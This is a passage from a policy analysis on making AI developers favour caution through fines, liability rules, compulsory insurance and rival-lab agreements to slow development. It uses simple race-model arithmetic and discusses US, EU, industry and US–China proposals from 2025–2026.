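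Kierans and colleagues argue that openness can also benefit developers. They cite nuclear security research suggesting that good records of how a company manages risk can satisfy insurers and courts while protecting sensitive details. They also credit aviation's rules on documentation and outside validation with reducing uncertainty about liability and so helping innovation. Both arguments rely on analogies to other industries, and the 737 MAX shows that aviation's paperwork can look complete while the checks behind it fail. Still, most of the facts an AI auditor would publish, such as whether a promised test took place, don't reveal how to build or attack a model.

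Tight restrictions on notes and copies make an audit hard to recheck. An auditor who can't keep evidence will struggle to defend a finding if the developer disputes it, and a government inspector can't retrace the auditor's steps. The developer could instead keep the auditor's working papers on its premises in a sealed archive that only the auditor and the inspector may open.

Redactions need a similar check. A developer might black out the finding that it skipped a test, arguing that even the test's name would reveal a weakness. The Illinois law requires the developer to describe and justify the redaction, but only someone who has read the original can tell whether the reason is genuine. The auditor has read it, but may be reluctant to challenge the developer if it hopes to be hired again next year.

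## Can fines, lawsuits and insurance make caution pay?

An audit can show that a developer broke its own rules, but the developer may still profit from breaking them. A fine or other penalty deters a company when the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is larger than the gain from the violation. If a company saves $10 million by skipping a test and has a one in five chance of having to pay the penalty, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter it.

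The rule applies to companies that make this comparison, and much less to the kind of drift that Vaughan found at NASA.

### Making the firm that causes a disaster pay

In the two-firm race, a disaster cost each firm 20, whichever of them caused it. Suppose a court now makes the firm that caused the disaster pay an extra sum, D.

Against a Careful rival, a Fast firm causes a disaster 16% of the time and a Careful firm 1% of the time, so going Fast adds 0.15 × D to a firm's expected costs. Before D is counted, going Fast is worth an extra 12.12, so caution becomes the better choice once D is above about 81. Against a Fast rival, going Fast adds only 0.096 × D to expected costs and is worth an extra 19.68 before D is counted, so D has to exceed 205 for caution to be the better choice.

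When the penalty D is between 81 and 205, each firm does best by matching the other. A D of 100 would keep two Careful firms careful, but it wouldn't slow down two firms that were already racing. A government can therefore use a smaller penalty if it acts before a race starts. If only half of disasters led to payment, the two thresholds would double to about 162 and 410.

### When a company can't pay

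In this race for a prize of 100, a firm worth 150 can't pay 205, so it treats any sum above 150 as 150. That isn't enough to make it slow down when its rival is Fast. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this limit weakens liability. A company takes care at a cost of x, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause a loss of L. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. But a company whose assets y are less than L can't lose more than y. If it is risk-neutral, it minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care.

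The effect depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders $1 billion, and a $30 million precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 5%. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking.

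Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. A company with assets of $400 million won't take it under strict liability, because it would save only 5% of $400 million, or $20 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability, which saves 10% of $400 million, or $40 million, so the company takes it. Shavell concludes that inability to pay weakens the incentive for caution less under negligence, although a company with less than $300 million would skip this precaution under either rule.

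*On the Judgment Proof Problem* challenges this conclusion. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, but the later paper finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence if care costs money. One difference is that the money a company facing ruin spends on care is money it might have lost to its victims anyway, which makes care cheaper. The discount is small for rare disasters. In the example, the company would still have an accident 5% of the time after taking the precaution, so $30 million of care effectively costs it $28.5 million.

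*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes a company's inability to pay from a low chance of being made to pay. Earlier writers had used the same terms for both, but the remedies differ. If half of all violators escape, doubling the penalty restores the incentive to take care, but a bigger penalty makes no difference to a company that would already lose everything.

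*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considered in 2025 whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, its rough estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed new money from investors, and many start-ups probably couldn't have paid. Anthropic has since become much richer. Before its listing, it held several times that sum in cash and short-term investments, although it also has large computing bills.

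A catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help could do trillions of dollars of damage, more than any developer could pay. Even a rich company can put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, which limits what victims can collect. It may also expect the government to rescue it if the economy or the armed forces depend on its models.

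Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that insures AI risks, but he doesn't think inability to pay is the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because he thinks competition and optimism influence them more. His view is an intuition, though it fits Robinson's account of OpenAI.

### Fines compared with an earlier launch

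The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

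To compare these fines with the gain from haste, take a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, which was Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. Assume that a new model raises revenue by 5% and that half of the increase is profit. Releasing the model a week earlier is then worth about $33 million. Assume also that a violation has a 10% chance of leading to the maximum fine. The percentages are invented, but they give an idea of scale:

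| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Earlier release worth the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | About half an hour |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | About an hour and a half |
| EU AI Act | $2.04 billion | $204 million | About six weeks |

Even if California were certain to impose its maximum fine, the company would earn the money back by launching about five hours earlier. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, lawmakers lowered the maximum from $10 million, but launching about two days earlier would have earned back even that amount.

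Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties. The amount must depend on how severe the violation was. A developer that broke 30 promises in its safety framework might owe $30 million, but the law has no rule for counting violations.

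The European fine is large enough to matter, but its maximum depends on the previous year's revenue, so it deters a fast-growing company less than a stable one. If the company's revenue had been $10 billion a year earlier, the maximum would be $300 million. A 10% chance of paying that is an expected loss of $30 million, slightly less than the company would gain by releasing one week earlier.

The laws are too new to estimate the chance of a fine from past cases. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, the Commission's power to fine model providers dates from August 2026, and New York can't fine anyone under its law before 2027. A small fine could still do some good if it worried customers or gave victims evidence for a lawsuit.

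### What victims have to prove in court

Lawsuits can cost much more than these fines. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had used pirated copies of their books. Copyright law sets a minimum award for each work, so authors can claim money without proving how much they lost. People hurt by an unsafe release usually have a harder case.

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In theory, a company fails to do so when it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In practice, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains, courts largely compare the company with the best practice in its industry. Competition between developers can therefore lower the legal standard. If every developer gives its testers only a week, a court may consider a week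 reasonable.

The victim must also show that the failure caused the harm. A fraudster might have written the same message without a chatbot. Causation is also difficult to show for the families suing OpenAI over deaths, because many things can contribute to a mental health crisis. When several companies' agents interact and cause damage, it may be impossible to trace it to one developer.

Courts may divide the blame, as the jury did between Tesla and the driver in the Key Largo crash. This is fair if both were at fault, but it can leave neither with enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a developer could prevent $100,000 of expected harm with a $50,000 safeguard. If it expects to bear 40% of the damages, the safeguard would save it only $40,000, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

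One solution is to put all the liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Trout reports that scholars increasingly agree, with various caveats, that this is the developer. But the developer can't be the right choice in every case. In the earlier example of the bank that screened loan applications, only the bank could decide to pay a person to check the rejections.

### The case for strict liability

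Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when the company holds most of the evidence. A developer also couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its rivals were equally hasty.

Strict liability would affect whether developers release a model at all. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, but a model will still do $80 million of expected harm to outsiders and earn the developer $50 million. Under negligence, the developer releases the model because it doesn't have to pay for the remaining harm. Strict liability would make it pay for that harm, which exceeds its earnings, so it would hold the model back. More generally, Shavell points out that a careful company under a negligence rule may do too much of a dangerous activity.

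Strict liability can also stop a release that would do more good than harm. If the same model is worth $60 million more to its users than they pay for it, the total benefit is $110 million against $80 million of harm. The developer would hold it back, because it would collect only $50 million and be liable for the full $80 million. This objection is weakest for catastrophes, where the harm could exceed any plausible benefit to users.

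Trout has proposed elsewhere that developers face strict liability only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Nobody else would be liable for these accidents, and the law would cap the developers' total liability. The cap would make the risk easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it.

### Punishing near misses

If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer or left no working courts, nobody could collect damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has therefore proposed punitive damages in smaller cases. A court would make the developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked as well as the accident that happened.

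Suppose a careless release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same fault. A large developer couldn't pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe, but it could pay $10 billion. If the court adds that $10 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer expects to pay the same $100 million for the risk of catastrophe.

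The court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about such risks. If it overestimated the chance tenfold, the award would be $100 billion. The proposal also depends on minor accidents with the same cause happening before the catastrophe. If a model behaved well until it did something disastrous, courts would have no earlier case to use.

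American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In the Tesla verdict, the ratio was between four and five. If the minor accident did $20 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. Legislators would probably have to change the law before a court could make such an award, and even then it might violate the constitutional right to due process.

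### When insurers reduce risk and when they only spread it

An insurer can turn a disaster that a company couldn't afford into a yearly bill that it can. Suppose D is 300 in the two-firm race and the law requires both firms to buy insurance against it. If the insurer can see how careful each firm is, it charges each one what it expects to pay out for it. The premium is 48 for a Fast firm with a Careful rival, but only 3 for each of two Careful firms. The firms' expected results after paying their premiums are:

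| What one firm can expect | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is Careful | 45.6 | 15.12 |
| If it is Fast | 12.72 | 6 |

Caution is now best whatever the rival does, even for a firm worth only 150.

If the insurer can't tell the firms apart, it charges everyone the same premium. Being Careful then doesn't lower a firm's premium, and the insurer pays D after a disaster, so both firms go Fast again. The insurance has removed whatever fear of liability they had, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. He warns that such requirements may also wrongly keep companies with few assets out of a business.

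*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects evidence about when insurers reduce harm. They put the most effort into a few large policies, because inspecting one big client costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention. Studies of oil spills and leaking storage tanks found that insurance reduced the danger, but insurance for small, frequent pollution had little benefit or made the pollution worse.

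Specialised insurers also do better, particularly mutuals, which their policyholders own. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Competition can weaken such efforts, since a rival can offer a lower price to a client that another insurer has just made safer.

Liability insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid paying for harm they cause. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach out of court, and insurers covering employment disputes have concentrated on teaching employers to avoid lawsuits. Strict liability leaves less room for this, because a company can't escape liability by hiding its carelessness. Insurers also struggle with deliberate attacks, fast-changing technology and harms that appear decades later.

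### What AI policies cover

Ordinary business insurance covers some harm from AI. A general liability policy may pay if an AI system in a machine injures someone, and a policy for professional errors may pay if an agent gives a customer faulty code. In 2025, brokers told Trout they expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. But few policies mentioned AI, so disputes over coverage were possible.

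Insurers have started to exclude the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An operator that renews its policy may therefore lose cover it had the year before. Meanwhile, the reinsurer Munich Re and specialists such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, have developed insurance specifically for AI.

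Catastrophes remain mostly uninsured. Standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another source said the amount was much lower. Either amount is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage above which a risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53.

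### Requiring developers to insure against catastrophe

Trout wants the law to require the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. Policies couldn't contain the usual exclusions, and a developer couldn't insure itself through a subsidiary, which would have little reason to challenge its parent.

Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects few to offer more than $500 million. He therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, and that governments threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if they don't. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about one day's revenue for Anthropic. The effect on safety depends on how much less a careful developer would pay. If a careful developer paid 5%, it would save $100 million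 a year, as much as it could gain from releasing a model three weeks earlier under the assumptions used for the fines.

Insurers probably couldn't tell the two developers apart. They have almost no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid lockdowns both caught them unprepared. Trout replies that government agencies would struggle too, and that insurers could require particular precautions as a condition of cover. Insurers could also base premiums on the size of a developer's business. That would make it more expensive to deploy AI widely but wouldn't reward better testing.

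The nuclear industry offers some support for a mutual. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant owners realised that one company's failure could ruin them all. They created a body to inspect one another's plants. Membership became a condition of buying insurance from their mutual, which now uses the inspections to set premiums. But the plants already had liability insurance before the accident, and a 1975 law had made all operators share the cost of a major one. The operators still didn't begin policing one another until after Three Mile Island.

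They also had a government regulator that could revoke their licences. A mutual of AI developers would belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain, and they might agree on lenient standards. Trout acknowledges that, under negligence law, a single insurer for the whole industry could even profit from keeping standards low, because courts would then expect less of its clients.

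## Can rival developers agree to hold back together?

Fines, lawsuits and insurance make going too fast more expensive. An agreement among rivals would instead reduce the risk that a careful firm loses to a hasty one. In 2026, the leaders of several AI companies began saying publicly that they wanted some kind of agreement.

### What an agreement needs

Suppose the firms in the two-firm race promise each other to be Careful. Either can still raise its expected result from 48.6 to 60.72 by quietly going Fast, a gain of 12.12. If the other firm has a one in four chance of finding out, the penalty must be above 48.48, nearly half the prize. An agreement that changes behaviour therefore needs:

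- a limit that people can measure, since firms can argue for ever about whether one of them was "careful";
- a way for the other firms, or somebody they trust, to see a breach;
- a cost that outweighs the gain from a breach, allowing for the chance of escaping detection;
- terms for firms that stay out. A firm that keeps its word while an outsider goes Fast gets 16.32, when it could have had 36 by racing too. Few companies will sign without a right to leave in that case, but a loosely worded right gives everyone an excuse.

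### Promising alone, promising if others do, and obeying a common rule

In a one-sided pledge, a company promises to hold back whatever its rivals do. With the original numbers this achieves nothing, because the best reply to a Careful rival is still to go Fast. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and more safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all may be better off. Firms in that model can respond to slightly less pressure with slightly more safety, whereas the two-firm example allows only two speeds.

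Such a commitment is hard to make convincing. Anthropic's old pledge to pause was unilateral, and the company replaced it in February 2026. Its chief executive still thinks setting an example works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Such requests may well spread practices that are easy to copy, but their success is weak evidence that a rival would copy a delay of several months. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

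A conditional pledge takes effect only if the others make it too. Signing one is safe in the two-firm race, because a firm whose rival refuses can still race and get 36. But once both have signed, each is tempted to break the pledge for the extra 12.12. Fudenberg and Koh found that repeated contact can keep them from breaking it, unless they can hide their progress.

Their model also describes how rivals might hold back. The leader moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then stops until the research or its rival catches up, while a firm that is behind keeps racing. An agreement that stops everyone at the same level of capability fits this pattern better than one that slows everyone equally. A pause doesn't remove existing danger, because in the model capabilities that are ahead of safety research keep creating risk until the research catches up.

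A binding common rule adds a penalty that the firms can't waive. If detection were certain, a penalty above 19.68 would make Careful the better choice whatever the rival did. That is far below the 205 a court would have to charge a firm for causing a disaster, because this penalty applies to every breach, not only those that end badly. But the rule needs an authority with power over every serious competitor.

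### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July that asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Soon afterwards, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who sign a statement can't commit their employers, and the statement doesn't yet limit anyone. Still, companies that distrust each other would find it hard to build those tools without government help.

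In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. They could help reveal a breach of an agreement to hold back, but the three steps did not define what would count as a breach.

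His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would fill part of this gap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main elements, including government power to block unsafe models and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. If AI models could build a new generation every 30 days, a 90-day wait before each one would cut the number of generations from about twelve a year to three. If a generation took six months, the same wait would cut the number only from two a year to about 1.3.

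Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. It also reports that the company has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. These measures are unilateral, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

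Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", as industry self-regulation with four layers of oversight. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Altman said the signatories also agreed to establish standards and best practices. The accord therefore gives the companies a place to negotiate a limit but sets no legal penalty for ignoring one.

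Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. A signatory that lied about keeping the accord might face a similar claim, though one that openly withdrew would be much harder to sue for deception.

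### Pachocki's common limits

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki called for restraint on 6 September, three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 22 November, in "Perplexity and Intelligence", he proposed that developers agree on limits none would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggested is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

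The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and 0.7 means about 50%.

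Perplexity has the advantage of not depending on a particular exam, which models may soon master. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total uncertainty of 1,000. One divides it into 1,250 tokens and scores 0.8, while the other divides it into 1,600 and scores 0.625. A limit that stopped training below 0.7 would stop only the second. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and measuring uncertainty per word or character would remove the difference.

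Zach Stein-Perlman raised stronger objections in a comment on the same post. Developers could make a model worse at predicting text while barely reducing the abilities they care about. The limit might also leave out the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful agent. Researchers would keep discovering better methods, so progress could jump as soon as the limit ended or someone stole the methods. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before deployment. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that limiting only the first stage of training isn't enough.

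Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman endorsed the idea, and OpenAI has separately promised to build voluntary standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support". Meta's Alexandr Wang also warned that humanity would struggle to control unconstrained self-improvement by AI, but sharing this concern doesn't commit developers to stop at a particular limit.

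| Proposal | What is the limit? | Who would see a breach? | What would a breach cost? | What about outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | The government would help build the tools | Nothing | It seeks an international effort |
| Amodei's two essays | A 60 to 90-day wait, and safety thresholds | Embedded evaluators and licensed testers | The government could block the model, if Congress passed the law | Talks with China, and export controls |
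| White House accord | None yet | An external auditor | Reputation | It doesn't bind them |
| Pachocki's common limits | A perplexity score that nobody has chosen yet | Undecided | Undecided | All the main rivals would have to join |

### When cooperation looks like collusion

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint promise to delay better products can look like one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses such restrictions on output alongside price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter useful cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what companies may do together.

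Rival developers already cooperate in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information. Competitors can usually exchange safety test methods, warn each other about a dangerous flaw and fund research together. The legal risk grows if they also discuss prices, customers or release dates, because knowing a rival's plans makes it easier to avoid competing.

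Antitrust law may prohibit an agreement to slow down even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that a group can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could defend a shared test before release as a technical standard that leaves them free to compete, but that defense would be weaker for a ban on training.

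Felstead suggests legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing, and guidance from regulators. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. If the partners notify the government, successful plaintiffs can generally recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages. The law is more helpful to companies that want to study safety together than to those that want to agree to stop training. The Justice Department can also review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge the plan.

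A limit set by Congress would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute haven't made a deal with each other. The law also generally protects rivals who lobby together for legislation. The employees' letter and Amodei's proposed law therefore carry less legal risk than common limits that the companies negotiated privately. An exemption for private limits would need to be narrow, since executives who meet to discuss safety thresholds could also use the meeting to keep prices high.

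### Sharing the prize, or paying to cooperate

Companies would have less reason to race if losing were less bad for them. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong's race model. Without the clause, and with full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chose a safety level of only 0.3.

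Now suppose the winner must donate 80% of the prize, and both firms value donated money at 60% of money they keep. If there is no disaster, losing is worth 0.48 to the runner-up. That weakens its incentive to cut precautions and overtake, so the leader can choose complete safety. The leader's expected result rises from 0.3 to 0.68, and the runner-up's from 0 to 0.48.

These gains depend on the firms caring about the causes their donations would support. If they place no value on donations, the clause shrinks the prize but doesn't change how much safety they choose. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no firm would give up profits alone, but any one firm could block the arrangement. The winner might also become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

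*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that helps laboratories share computing power, data and designs. It charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on AI safety research. For example, two laboratories might gain $100 million from working together, but need to spend $60 million finding out what they can share, negotiating and checking compliance. If the intermediary did all this for $40 million, they would keep a combined $60 million instead of $40 million. Once they had met, they could save $20 million each by making the next deal without it. But if it then refused to serve them again, each laboratory would lose $30 million for every similar deal it missed.

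The deals also speed up AI, so Kapelko sets the fee to match the expected damage from the acceleration. His argument fails if the research the fee pays for makes models more capable as well as safer. Extra deals could then add more danger than protection, and expanding the intermediary wouldn't help. Antitrust authorities would also ask why leading competitors were pooling their data and designs.

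Joint safety research is simpler because the companies could start it without agreeing on any limit. Felstead's examples include shared computing power for safety tests and prompt disclosure of accidents and near misses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when that research moves almost as fast as AI development can. The companies would still need an agreement to hold back, though joint research can help them keep it.

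### The case against slowing down together

An agreement among American companies could help rivals elsewhere. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that leading US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed and didn't depend on American advances, two to four 90-day waits could use up that lead. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to combine slower development with export controls, which could preserve some of the lead that American developers would lose by slowing down.

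A developer's rivals can also be domestic. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. In *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's delay of its own Muse model and implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. His example supports the view that companies can respond to particular faults without a common limit, but it doesn't show that they would hold back if a rival were about to overtake them.

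Critics also suspect that leading developers want rules to keep their lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also thinks Amodei neglects the danger of giving officials power to stop AI systems without ensuring that the officials behave well. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an openly partisan column, claims that Anthropic's investors, associates and allies would control the institutions that enforced his rules. A government could reduce the risk of such control by choosing evaluators itself and barring those with ties to the companies they examine.

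When a developer supports common safety rules, it is hard to tell self-interest from sincere concern. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that wanted to exclude newcomers might support the same rules. The details of a rule are better evidence of a company's motives than its public statements. Paperwork that costs every developer $10 million burdens small developers most, while a cap on capability stops the leaders first. But even a cap can protect the leaders, since nobody is allowed to overtake them while it lasts.

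Delay also harms people. Suppose AI would help to develop treatments that save a million lives a year, and an agreement postponed them by six months. About 500,000 people would die whom the treatments could have saved. To prevent more deaths than it caused on average, the agreement would have to cut the probability of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by more than 0.05 percentage points. People who think the danger is small, or that six months wouldn't reduce it, can reasonably oppose the delay.

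Others reject the proposals because they want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams also reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances.

### Washington and Beijing

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress have done little to pass it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. But they may clash with Trump, who opposes broad restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. If he vetoed a limit on the speed of AI development, Congress would need two-thirds majorities in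 both houses to override him.

The Trump administration has been more willing to talk to China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei praised the reporting channel, but it doesn't limit what either country may train, and a government could still stay silent about an accident it caused. Still, the two governments would need a habit of reporting accidents to each other before either could trust the other to report a breach of an agreement to hold back.
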